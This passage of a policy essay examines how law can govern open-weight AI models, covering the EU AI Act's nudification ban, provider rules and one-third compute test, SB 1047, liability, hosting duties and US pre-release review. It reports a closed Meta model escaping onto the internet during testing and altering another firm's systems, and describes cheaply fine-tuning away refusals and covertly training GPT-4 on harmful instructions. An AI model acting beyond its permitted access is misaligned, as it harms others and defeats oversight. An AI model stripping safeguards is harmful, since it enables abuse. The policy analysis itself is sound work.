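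Their position paper cites other work for this claim, but there is good evidence elsewhere. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a formula that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It used each patient's predicted cost as a measure of how ill they were. Because less money was spent on Black patients than on other patients with the same illnesses, the formula rated them as healthier than they were. The researchers calculated that correcting it would have raised the share of chosen patients who were Black from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

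A developer often can't fix such problems in advance. Raman and colleagues give the example of a developer that trains a language model never to produce racist language. The model might then be unable to help find clauses in old property deeds that barred people of certain races from owning a house. Raman and colleagues want regulators to look at whole systems, and to consider how severe the harm is, whether people can avoid the system, how many people it affects and who bears the burden.

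For harms like these, copying a model does little to weaken use-based rules. A lender has to deal with the public to refuse someone a loan. If a thousand lenders run copies of the same biased model, the rule applies to each of them. Each has an address and customers, so the regulator can find it without knowing where its copy came from.

Even here, use-based rules can miss problems, such as a fault that many institutions share. If several employers, landlords and lenders use the same base model, the same person may lose out every time, and an inspector who looks at one system at a time won't notice. Raman and colleagues want providers to disclose whom they supply, but the developer of an open-weight model can't fully do this.

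These rules can also leave out systems that only assist a person. New York City's law on hiring software exempted tools with human oversight, although studies have found that such oversight often fails to prevent bias. The EU's exception for preparatory work could have the same weakness.

### When the user is already breaking the law

A use-based duty works only if the operator knows about it, has something to lose by ignoring it, and can be inspected. A gang running a private copy of a model meets at most the first condition.

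An extra duty would change little for fraudsters. Suppose, hypothetically, that fraud carries five years in prison and the police catch one offender in 50, so the expected sentence is about five weeks. If a new law added a sixth year for using an unregistered AI system, the expected sentence would rise by about a week. Doubling the chance of being caught would raise it by about five weeks. Better ways of finding offenders would help the police more than another offence to charge them with.

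A rule that takes effect at deployment can also come too late. It is early enough to be useful when an employer wrongly rejects an applicant, because the employer can reconsider. But when the user is hidden, the harm is usually the first thing anyone else sees, and some harms can't be undone. Only those involved earlier, such as the developer that trained the model and the site that hosted it, could have acted before the harm. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system, and that ruling out either is unhelpful.

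Narayanan and Kapoor would partly agree. They never claimed that duties on deployers would stop criminals. Defences such as email scanners also have a great advantage, because nobody has to find the attacker first. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that everyone who hosts a model, open or closed, should have to monitor and report misuse. This duty would cover a copy on a commercial service but not one on a private server.

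Parts of their essay are out of date. They judged that open models added little risk in finding software flaws automatically, and asked for early warning of any model that could carry out a complex attack by itself. Closed models gained this ability in the spring of 2026, and an open-weight model followed in the autumn. This supports their call for early warning and makes defences outside the model more urgent. A hidden user can now also do more damage before those defences are ready.

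They acknowledge that sexual images are the hardest case for their position. They treat images of child abuse as an exception, because such an image is wrong whatever anybody does with it. They first put fake nudes of adults in the same category, but withdrew this when a reader pointed out that a model can't detect whether the person pictured has consented. They still think it worthwhile for developers to block all nudes, and judged that open models add substantial risk here. No equivalent of an email scanner could protect someone from a stranger who makes a fake nude of her at home.

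### The ban on "nudification" apps

The EU has now tried to regulate this use. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has banned AI systems that make realistic sexual or intimate images of an identifiable person without their explicit consent, and systems that make child abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

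The ban covers more than use. Under the European Union's text, a provider may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make such images. The provider also may not do so if all three of these conditions are met: the system's design makes such images a foreseeable and reproducible result, users can get them without "significant technical modification", and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks the law only by using a system for the banned purpose. The ban applies to companies of any size, and the exemption for open-source systems doesn't apply.

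How well this works will depend on the form in which people get the tool.

**Websites and apps.** A site that offers to undress photographs is clearly illegal, but nine of the ten most popular ones were still accessible in the EU on 3 December, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). The ban had applied for only one day, which is too short a time to judge it, but there are many targets. Ding and Suresh (2025) counted nearly 200 nudifying programs, alongside open-source models for swapping faces. The European Commission has started with companies it can easily find. Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reports that it has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep such apps from spreading on their platforms.

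**Demos on a hosting site.** Hugging Face lets users publish "Spaces", which are models that visitors can use in a browser. AI Forensics, a non-profit, tested the most popular image-editing Spaces with one plain request. Stan (2026) reports in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* that seven of the top nine undressed the woman in the picture, and that Gemini and ChatGPT refuse this kind of request.

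For *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), AI Forensics set up a few image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face to see what visitors would ask for. Of the requests, 73 per cent were sexual, and 83 per cent of those sought to undress or sexualise somebody. These visitors don't represent everyone who uses Hugging Face, but there is plainly demand for such images. Only 3 per cent of the Spaces that AI Forensics audited showed any sign of moderation.

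The ban should cover many of these Spaces, because each is a complete system that produces the images on request and has no safeguards. The provider is probably the person who published the Space, who may be anonymous. Hugging Face's position is less clear. The AI Act doesn't change the EU's liability rules for hosting companies, which generally protect a host until it learns of illegal content.

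Without waiting for complaints, a host could look for tools that can produce non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026) describes checking whether a tool's explicit output still shows the person in the input picture. The tool has no way to verify whether that person consented, but a tester can find out whether it will undress people at all.

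It would now be illegal to sell DeepNude, a downloadable undressing program, but a ban on sales doesn't remove existing copies, and neither did its maker's decision to withdraw it. The ban also may not cover everyone who shares a copy, because the Act defines placing a system on the market as part of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. A hobbyist who posts an undressing program on a forum for free might argue that this isn't a commercial activity.

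**Weights and add-ons.** A published image model is harder still to fit into the ban, since a file of weights without an interface may not count as an AI system. If it does count, how the ban applies depends largely on what "significant technical modification" means. Making one of the add-ons for depicting real people that Hawkins and colleagues found changes the model but takes little work. The Commission has published draft guidelines on the ban and is taking comments until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

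The European Union's list of possible safeguards includes cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and detecting abuse. Only the first two affect the model's weights and so remain in every copy. To comply, the developer of an open-weight image model would therefore have to change the model itself, so a rule about a use would partly regulate the model. The text says that any corrective measures should be reasonable given how the provider released the system, and mentions open-source releases as an example.

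Filtering training data can only help with new models. Stability AI filtered explicit images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0 in 2022, but the weights of earlier versions were already public, so people could keep using them.

Someone who uses a home computer to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph may fall outside the ban, because personal use is exempt. The victim would do better to rely on criminal law, though regulators might argue that a crime is never purely personal and so the exemption doesn't apply. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise producing and then publishing such an image. It does not cover someone who makes an image and keeps it to themselves, and that person will probably never be discovered.

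Britain has used criminal law to target tools for making fake intimate images. The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) is guidance for police on the new offences. Such an offence can apply to a hobbyist as well as a company, though the police still have to find the hobbyist.

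## Who answers for a copied or modified model?

In the clinic example, one company trained the model, a software firm fine-tuned it and the clinic runs the result. If the firm had also put its version on a public site, a hosting company and unknown users would be involved too. When somebody gets advice from a copy to take a dangerous dose, each party can blame another. Under the EU's AI Act, most of the duties fall on whoever counts as the "provider".

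### Who is the provider of a copy?

The provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or pays someone else to, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to common cases. If a developer uploads its model to someone else's repository, the developer is the provider, not the repository's owner. Copying a model onto a customer's own machines also counts as supplying it. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from its distribution, a company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU becomes the provider instead.

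Someone who only reposts a model's files probably has no duties as a provider, because they neither developed the model nor were the first to supply it. The same seems true of groups that compress popular models, although three of them accounted for over a fifth of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues counted. The original developer remains the provider, even though it can no longer control the model.

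If a model has systemic risk, its developer must report serious security breaches to the EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. The Commission counts the theft of a model's weights as such a breach. The duty to report doesn't make the developer answerable for what the thief does next.

### The one-third rule

Fine-tuning is a harder case because the result is partly the modifier's own work. The Commission treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its practical test is whether the modification used more than a third as much computing as training the original.

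For an ordinary language model that uses all its weights on every token, the Commission gives the approximation

training compute ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. (Roughly two of the six operations run the model, and the other four work out how to adjust each weight.)

Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so the one-third threshold is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning all its weights on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/50,000 of the threshold. If an H100 chip runs at 40 per cent of its rated speed and rents for $2 an hour (round figures for illustration), the fine-tuning takes 29 chip-hours and costs about $60. Reaching the threshold would take about 1.5 million chip-hours and cost around $3 million.

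The number of weights is the same before and after modification, so it cancels out, and the rule in effect compares amounts of training text. A modifier of this model would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens to become a provider. The Commission chose a relative threshold because, under a fixed one, people who modify large models would become providers sooner than people who make the same change to small ones.

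Fixed thresholds apply only if the modifier doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it. They are a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it doesn't. For the 70-billion-weight model, the second threshold is about 79 billion training tokens instead of 5 trillion. That is 63 times lower, but the fine-tuning in the example would still be nearly 800 times too small to reach it.

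A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if it started from a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model has systemic risk too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on all the safety duties. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications might meet the threshold at first and described the threshold as mainly forward-looking.

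### What a small change can do

The $60 run is large enough to remove a model's refusals. The Combating Terrorism Center cited an experiment that removed them from a 70-billion-parameter model for under $200. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident.

Small changes can also add abilities. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites a study of techniques such as teaching a model to use a web browser or to choose among several answers. Most of these techniques improved test scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Those that involved fine-tuning typically used less than 1 per cent of the original training compute, which is less than a thirtieth of the EU's threshold.

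The one-third test also measures each modification separately. If four firms improve a model in turn, each using a tenth of the original training compute, their combined compute exceeds a third but no single firm's does. Distillation is even harder to cover. A developer training a student model must count the compute it used to generate unpublished training answers, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A student can therefore stay below the systemic-risk threshold even if its teacher is well above it.

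The Commission calls the one-third figure an "indicative criterion", so it could still treat some modifiers below that threshold as providers. Someone who strips the safeguards from a very capable model, for example, has arguably changed its systemic risk a great deal. But in its questions and answers on the guidelines, the Commission describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional cases, when they use more than a third of the original compute. A firm that stays below that threshold can reasonably assume it is exempt. The guidelines aren't binding, however, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

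The Commission set the threshold partly because the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk. This implies that when a developer assesses a model with systemic risk, it should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including a $60 fine-tune. But the model in the example is below 10^25 FLOP, so its developer doesn't have to make this assessment unless the Commission designates the model as having systemic risk. The modifier has no duty under the model rules either, so someone could release a version without refusals that nobody had been required to test for dangerous abilities.

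### The open-source exemption

Developers of open models can have even fewer duties. If a general-purpose model qualifies as free and open-source, its provider doesn't have to write technical documentation for regulators, supply documentation to companies that build on the model, or appoint a representative in the EU. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data, because an open release often reveals little about the data.

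To qualify, the developer must publish the weights under a licence that lets anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model. Licences that limit use to research or require businesses to buy a separate licence don't qualify. The developer may check users' identities for security, and may forbid uses that would seriously threaten public safety or fundamental rights, as long as the restriction is proportionate. It must also publish the model's architecture and enough information for other people to use the model.

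The developer can't make money from access either. The Commission counts it as payment if users have to buy support, if the only site offering the model carries paid advertisements, or if the developer collects users' personal data for anything beyond security. The developer can still sell optional services. The recipient can release a modified version under closed terms, so the clinic's supplier could start from an exempt model and sell its own version privately.

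The exemption does not apply if the model has systemic risk. The developer must do the paperwork and take on the safety duties, even though it gives the model away.

For less powerful models, the exemption rests on the idea that openness already provides transparency. That is true for an expert who can study the weights, but a small software firm may learn more from a plain account of what the developer tested and what went wrong, which the exemption lets the developer omit. Williams and colleagues warn that modifiers without this information may struggle to tell whether their changes are dangerous.

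### When a new purpose creates a new provider

The rules on high-risk systems use a different test, with no minimum amount of computing. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, anyone becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on an existing one, substantially modify it, or change the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the example of a company that licenses a general chatbot system and uses it to build a recruiting tool. The company writes a standard prompt, feeds in a job description and a batch of CVs, and gets back a ranked shortlist. This makes it the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has trained nothing. The clinic's supplier could be in the same position if its assistant counts as a medical device that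 needs an outside safety assessment.

CERRE also describes less clear cases. Suppose the company gives the same chatbot to all its staff, and people in the personnel department use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates before ranking them by hand. It isn't obvious whether the company has changed the system's purpose. If it has, a great many ordinary employers could become providers without noticing. An AI agent could also drift into such a task on its own, without anyone having chosen the new purpose. The AI Office was still preparing guidance on these questions in June 2026. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the companies that supported or gave input to CERRE's series, though the paper gives only its author's views.)

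Once there is a new provider, the original one no longer has a provider's duties for that particular system, but it must help the new provider. Since this year's amendments, that help explicitly includes technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. The original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use might be enough.

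A supplier whose model goes into a high-risk system must also agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and technical help it will give. Suppliers of most free and open-source components are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. On its face, this requires the developer of an open general-purpose model to make agreements with companies it may not know exist, because they downloaded its weights anonymously.

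Here is how the EU rules would apply to several changes to the 70-billion-weight model:

| Change | Extra training compute | New provider of a general-purpose model? | New provider of a high-risk system? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressing the model and reposting it | Little or none | Probably not | No |
| Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens, which removes its refusals | 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP | No, under the one-third test | Only if the new purpose is high-risk |
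| Training on 6 trillion more tokens | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP | Yes | Only if the new purpose is high-risk |
| Building a tool that ranks job applicants with a prompt | None | No | Yes, with duties from 2 December 2027 |

The two tests work well for a company that adapts a model for hiring or medicine and sells it openly. They do little about the person in the second row, who may have neither a business nor a declared purpose.

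### How SB 1047 would have divided the duties

California's vetoed SB 1047, by contrast, would have required the original developer of a covered model to take reasonable care that neither the model nor its "derivatives" posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a catastrophe. Derivatives included unchanged copies, copies combined with other software, and fine-tuned versions below a certain size.

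Under SB 1047, a modifier would have become the developer of a new covered model, and taken over responsibility for it, only if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million. This compute threshold was just under a third of the 10^26 FLOP at which the bill began to apply, similar to the EU's later figure. But SB 1047 explicitly extended the original developer's duties to smaller changes, whereas the EU's guidelines only imply this, and only for models with systemic risk.

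Open-weight developers had reason to worry about this duty, because they can't supervise strangers who fine-tune their models. The bill partly allowed for this by requiring reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and by limiting the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. The duty would still have pushed developers, before publishing the weights, to test what a model could do with its safeguards removed, as OpenAI later did with gpt-oss. SB 1047 would not have covered gpt-oss or the 70-billion-weight model, which were both too small.

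### Duties upstream, downstream or under existing law

Williams and colleagues, writing mainly about the EU and Britain, compare ways a government could deal with developers who modify another party's model. They think the approaches work best in combination. They call these developers "downstream" and include anyone who builds software around another party's model. The "upstream" developer is the one who trained the original.

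#### Rules for the original developer

A government could require the original developer to test which modifications would make its model dangerous and to leave a safety margin for the modifications it expects. It could also require the developer to check who its customers are, restrict fine-tuning, and cut off anyone who breaks the rules. These duties would fall on a small number of well-resourced companies, some of which already do much of this.

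Most of these measures need a closed model, and even then they can fail. Williams and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's own fine-tuning service to covertly train GPT-4 to act on harmful instructions. For measures to work on an open model, developers have to take them before the weights are public, such as by testing the model, filtering its training data or deciding not to publish. If those measures fail, a regulator with powers only over the original developer can't act against the modifier. The developer might also set up a subsidiary to do fine-tuning it is barred from doing, or ban useful modifications to protect itself.

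#### Rules for the modifier

A government could instead require modifiers to register, test their versions, replace any safeguards they removed and report incidents. A regulator could then act directly against a company that sells a model without its safeguards, and a well-meaning firm would know what to do. But there are many modifiers. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Many are small, and some may ignore the rules if enforcement is weak. An anonymous hobbyist or a criminal is even less likely to register.

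Williams and colleagues outline a narrower rule to limit how many people would be regulated. It would apply only to people who modify an already regulated model, and only if they knowingly and significantly altered its safeguards or had other reasons to believe they had created an unacceptable risk. They would have to register, then show that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it. They could be exempt if the original developer had shown that the model was safe even without safeguards.

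This would be a better test than compute for the $60 fine-tune, because it depends on what the modifier did. But intent is harder to prove than a FLOP count, and the rule would not cover the clinic's supplier if the supplier weakened the refusals by accident and had no reason to suspect it. The rule would also not cover the 70-billion-weight model if regulation began at 10^25 FLOP.

#### Guidance and liability

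The lightest approach is to publish voluntary guidance and rely on tort law, under which people who carelessly injure others may have to compensate them. Tort law has no size threshold, and it can cover dangers legislators did not foresee. It also suits the clinic, where an injured patient could sue a known clinic or software firm. The contract between the firm and the original developer might determine which of them ultimately pays.

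Liability works much less well when nobody knows who made the copy. A victim must usually show that a particular party was careless and that this caused the injury. Developers know far more than victims about how their models work, and the evidence may be on a stranger's computer. Compensation also comes after the harm, and nobody who modified a model could pay for a very large disaster. Voluntary guidance could help indirectly, because a court might use it to decide what reasonable care means.

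A new EU directive on product liability, which member states must put into national law by 9 December 2026, removes some of these obstacles. It treats software, including AI, as a product, so an injured person has to prove a defect but not carelessness. A court can presume the defect if the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, is liable as a manufacturer. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it usually wouldn't apply to a hobbyist's upload.

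Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now, and placing duties on original developers once governments regulate those developers. They would wait for more evidence of harm before introducing rules for modifiers. In March 2025, they found verifiable examples "surprisingly scarce". The evidence is now stronger for image models, because the Internet Watch Foundation found 202 custom models on one forum, but it is still thin for fine-tuned language models.

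### What the EU has enforced so far

The Commission could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

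The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). It also opened a channel for companies that build on a model to report problems. In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

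All of these steps concern model providers, and the Commission is not publicly known to have treated a fine-tuner as one. The one-third figure also appears to be unchanged since July 2025. A much lower threshold would be hard to enforce. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Hugging Face lists well over a million models. Uuk also reports on an open letter criticising the EU for relying on providers' own declarations and urging it to build the capacity to check them, including how much compute providers used. A modifier's compute would be at least as hard to check.

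### What hosting sites have to remove

A company that hosts a model has its own duties, though storing the model doesn't make it the provider. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a host is generally not liable for illegal files its users upload unless it knows about them and fails to remove them promptly. It must let people report illegal content and tell uploaders why it removed their files. These duties apply to hosts of any size, unlike the rules for services with 45 million users. The Act bars governments from requiring hosts to check everything users upload.

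A dangerous model may be legal. No general EU rule makes it illegal to publish a language model that never refuses a request, so a complaint about one doesn't oblige the host to act. The host has a clearer duty if the files are illegal, as models customised to depict child abuse victims will be in Britain once the new offence is in force.

American law is similar in this respect. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects websites from most civil claims over what their users post, though courts have hardly tested how it applies to model weights. Copyright is an exception, which is why Meta could use copyright notices against a script for downloading LLaMA. Since May 2026, the Take It Down Act has required many platforms to remove a non-consensual intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the victim. The act doesn't cover the model that made the image, so someone could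 use the same downloadable file to make another after the first is taken down.

Hosts' rules often go further than the law. Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without the consent of the people in it, and it can label a model, restrict access to it or remove it. GitHub prohibits tools designed to make such images. But Hugging Face evidently tolerates the thousands of models that Casper found there with their safeguards removed. Some of the people who use these models are researchers who study how safeguards fail.

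Removing a file from one site doesn't keep it off others. Models of real people that Civitai had deleted reappeared on Hugging Face. A host can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents. But changing a single weight or compressing the model changes the hash, so to recognise a modified copy, the host would need to compare the weights or test what the model does. Williams and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage hosts to adopt guidance, but leave open whether hosts should have new legal duties.

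A host that also runs models for its visitors can see their requests, so it has less excuse for not knowing what the models do. It may also lose some legal protection, because EU courts deny the liability exemption to companies that take an active role in the content instead of just storing it.

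## Should a model be reviewed before its weights are published?

A hosting site can delete a model only after people have had a chance to download it, and nobody can withdraw the downloaded copies. To stop a dangerous release completely, someone has to act before the developer uploads the weights. In 2026 the United States set up a programme that lets the government test some powerful models before release. According to press reports, the programme leaves out open-weight models.

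### The American testing programme

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to set up the programme. They had to develop a classified test of models' hacking ability and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify.

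The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, give the government early access, and help choose "trusted partners" who receive the model early to better secure critical infrastructure. The government can have the model for up to 30 days before those partners receive it. The public release could come even later, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before release.

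Officials presented the framework to AI companies at the White House on 4 August but did not publish it. Most of what outsiders know comes from anonymous sources, many of them in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The order classified the hacking test but not the framework. An official quoted in Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

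| | Executive order (published) | Framework (press reports only) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks, with neither term clearly defined |
| Open-weight models | Not mentioned | Excluded, with a clause against reading the framework as a restriction on open models already released |
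| Foreign models | Not mentioned | Apparently outside it |
| Compulsory? | No, and it authorises no licence or permit for releasing a model | No |
| Conditions during the review | Confidentiality and security requirements | High-security storage, detailed access logs, and limits on employees' access |

*White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that three people familiar with the policy gave Politico the same account of the exemption. The two outlets may have shared sources, but no official has publicly contradicted them.

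The reports are less clear about foreign models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) describes an exemption for open models made by American companies, which might suggest that Chinese ones are covered. But Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), which relays American press reports, describes a programme that covers only closed American models. A lobbyist quoted in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) said the programme was "never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", because it depends on developers who want to cooperate with Washington. Chinese open-weight models therefore seem to be outside the programme both because their weights are open and because they are foreign. They could still face other American restrictions that officials were considering separately.

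The exemption may not last. *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that officials told companies at the August meeting that they might add open models. A week later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in the* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. The framework was still unpublished in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question. By early December, there was no public sign that the White House had published the framework or ended the exemption.

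### What would a review put at risk?

The administration has argued that open models lower costs, help academic research, and let companies and governments use AI without sending sensitive data to a provider. It also sees a national advantage in having the rest of the world build on American models. On the day of the White House meeting, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in a speech that he wanted American open-source AI to become the preferred choice of "planet Earth" (Nextgov, *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide*, 2026).

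These benefits are real. The clinic keeps its patients' records on its own server, and a start-up can adapt a model without depending on a rival's prices. Researchers often need the weights to study a model's internal workings, and the people who showed how cheaply its refusals can be removed needed them too. Security teams can run an open model on their own networks without waiting for anyone to choose them as trusted partners. Tse and colleagues add that open release spreads influence over AI beyond a few rich companies and countries.

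A month's review would delay these benefits without removing them. The delay still has a cost, especially for a small company racing a rival, and it makes sense to pay it only if

chance of finding a serious problem × harm avoided > cost of the delay

For a model small enough to run on a phone, the chance is usually close to zero, so reviewing all of the million-plus models on Hugging Face would mostly waste time. Tse and colleagues limit their framework to open models that approach or match the frontier in some dangerous area.

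The competition argument is stronger against the reviewers, because a government that can delay a product can also favour the companies it knows. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials largely left open-source developers out of the August preview. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the programme a "de facto licensing regime". The exemption doesn't necessarily protect open developers from this favouritism. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some fear customers will choose closed models because the government has approved them, and that companies working with open weights don't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Publishing the rules and letting open developers volunteer for review would solve much of this problem.

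The argument from national advantage also doesn't require exempting open-weight models from review. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) argues that if America abandons open-weight models, other countries will use Chinese ones. Hedlin wants the government to promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet set standards for performance and safety. Somebody would have to test the models before paying, so his plan amounts to a review with a payment for passing. He also thinks China would take a proposal for shared safety standards more seriously if America had open models that were subject to them.

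Cairncross objected more broadly that any regulatory regime would be "obsolete 48 hours after" officials finished it. That is a good reason to avoid writing a particular test into law, but a weaker reason to exempt open models, since the same officials evidently think they can keep a test for closed models up to date.

### Testing a model whose safeguards will come off

Another argument for the exemption is that testing an open model is pointless, since anyone can strip out its safeguards afterwards. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, points out in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (August 2026) that people can remove safeguards from closed models too, by fine-tuning them or distilling them into another model. He thinks the possibility of removal is no excuse for leaving safeguards out.

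This is only partly convincing, since safeguards last much longer on a closed model because its operator can intervene. MacCarthy's comparison of two Meta models is stronger. Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model, got onto the internet during a security test because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. MacCarthy sees no sense in exempting that version from the testing because of a business decision to publish its weights. Tse and colleagues go further and treat a change in how a model is released as a reason to test it again.

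The futility argument also depends on the review testing the model's safeguards, but the review could instead test what the model can do without them. In a hypothetical example, a model completes 5 of 100 hacking tasks as released, because it refuses most of them. After the reviewers remove its refusals it completes 60, and after further training on hacking it completes 65. Once somebody uploads a copy with the refusals removed, the score of 5 is no longer useful, but a review that reported the score of 65 would already have accounted for that copy.

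In symbols, the reviewers want to know

worst case = max S(m), over every change m that an attacker could afford

where S(m) is the model's score after the change. They can try only some of the possible changes, so their result is a minimum, and it can rise later as people find better training methods and tools. A sensible reviewer would leave a margin for this.

Tse and colleagues describe four groups of attackers. Ordinary users rely on published tricks, skilled developers can fine-tune on a single machine, professional teams can retrain a whole model, and well-resourced actors have skills and computers comparable to the developer's. Reviewers should test against the stronger groups, because ordinary users can download a model whose safeguards a professional team has removed.

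The American order calls for a test of "advanced cyber capabilities", a kind of test that remains useful. The exemption also doesn't prevent more tests like the one the British and American institutes ran on Kimi K3 before its weights were published. In that test, the institutes used Moonshot's hosted version, so they could not try retraining the model.

MacCarthy also argues that a review needs consequences, including a ban on models that fail. The next section considers whether a ban can work once people have downloaded a model. Before release, a developer could respond to a bad result by keeping the model closed, weakening one ability, or waiting while software companies fix the flaws it can exploit. It would usually be too late to leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is the most durable safeguard, because that would require retraining the model. The White House reportedly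 encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible, but an earlier test would be more useful for open models.

### How much does a release add?

A high score on a test of dangerous capabilities doesn't show that publishing the model would add risk, because attackers may already have something as good. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposes six steps for working out the marginal risk, meaning the risk that the release adds. The steps below use Kimi K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model that matched Anthropic's Mythos 5 at hacking, as the example.

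1. **Name the threat.** This means saying who would attack whom, and how. Suppose a small criminal gang wants to break into the clinic's network and lock its patient records until the clinic pays.
2. **Estimate the risk without the release.** Gangs were doing this to hospitals long before language models, with stolen passwords and bought software. They could also have used Kimi K3.
3. **List the existing defences.** The clinic has its updates, access limits and backups. An operator's filters also hinder a gang that uses a closed model.
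4. **Look for evidence of what the release adds.** The UK AI Security Institute's tests are good evidence of greater ability on simulated networks. There is no published comparison of real gangs with and without the model.
5. **Ask how easily people can defend against the addition.** The clinic's supplier can use the same model to look for weaknesses first, though old equipment may have no fix to install.
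6. **State the assumptions and uncertainties.** Someone might restore the exploit-writing ability that Moonshot weakened before publishing the model. It is also unclear how many gangs could get a full copy running.

The sum at the end is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Imagine that gangs make 100 attempts a year and each success costs the victim $50,000. If Kimi K3 succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts and K3.1 Pro in 30, the yearly harm rises from $500,000 to $1.5 million, and the release accounts for $1 million of it. If another developer would have published an equally good model three months later, the release accounts for only about $250,000. (The two success rates come from tests on different simulated networks, so they are only an illustration.)

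The release of K3.1 Pro probably added some risk of hacking, though nobody can yet reliably estimate how much. Kapoor and colleagues were considering much weaker models when they judged in early 2024 that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws.

The American government took a similar approach in July 2024, when NTIA concluded from its review of open-weight models that there was too little evidence to justify restricting them. It advised the government to monitor them instead, by collecting and evaluating evidence and being ready to act if the risks grew. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024. But monitoring requires tests, so NTIA's advice doesn't support exempting the most capable open models from testing in 2026.

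#### Choosing what to compare with

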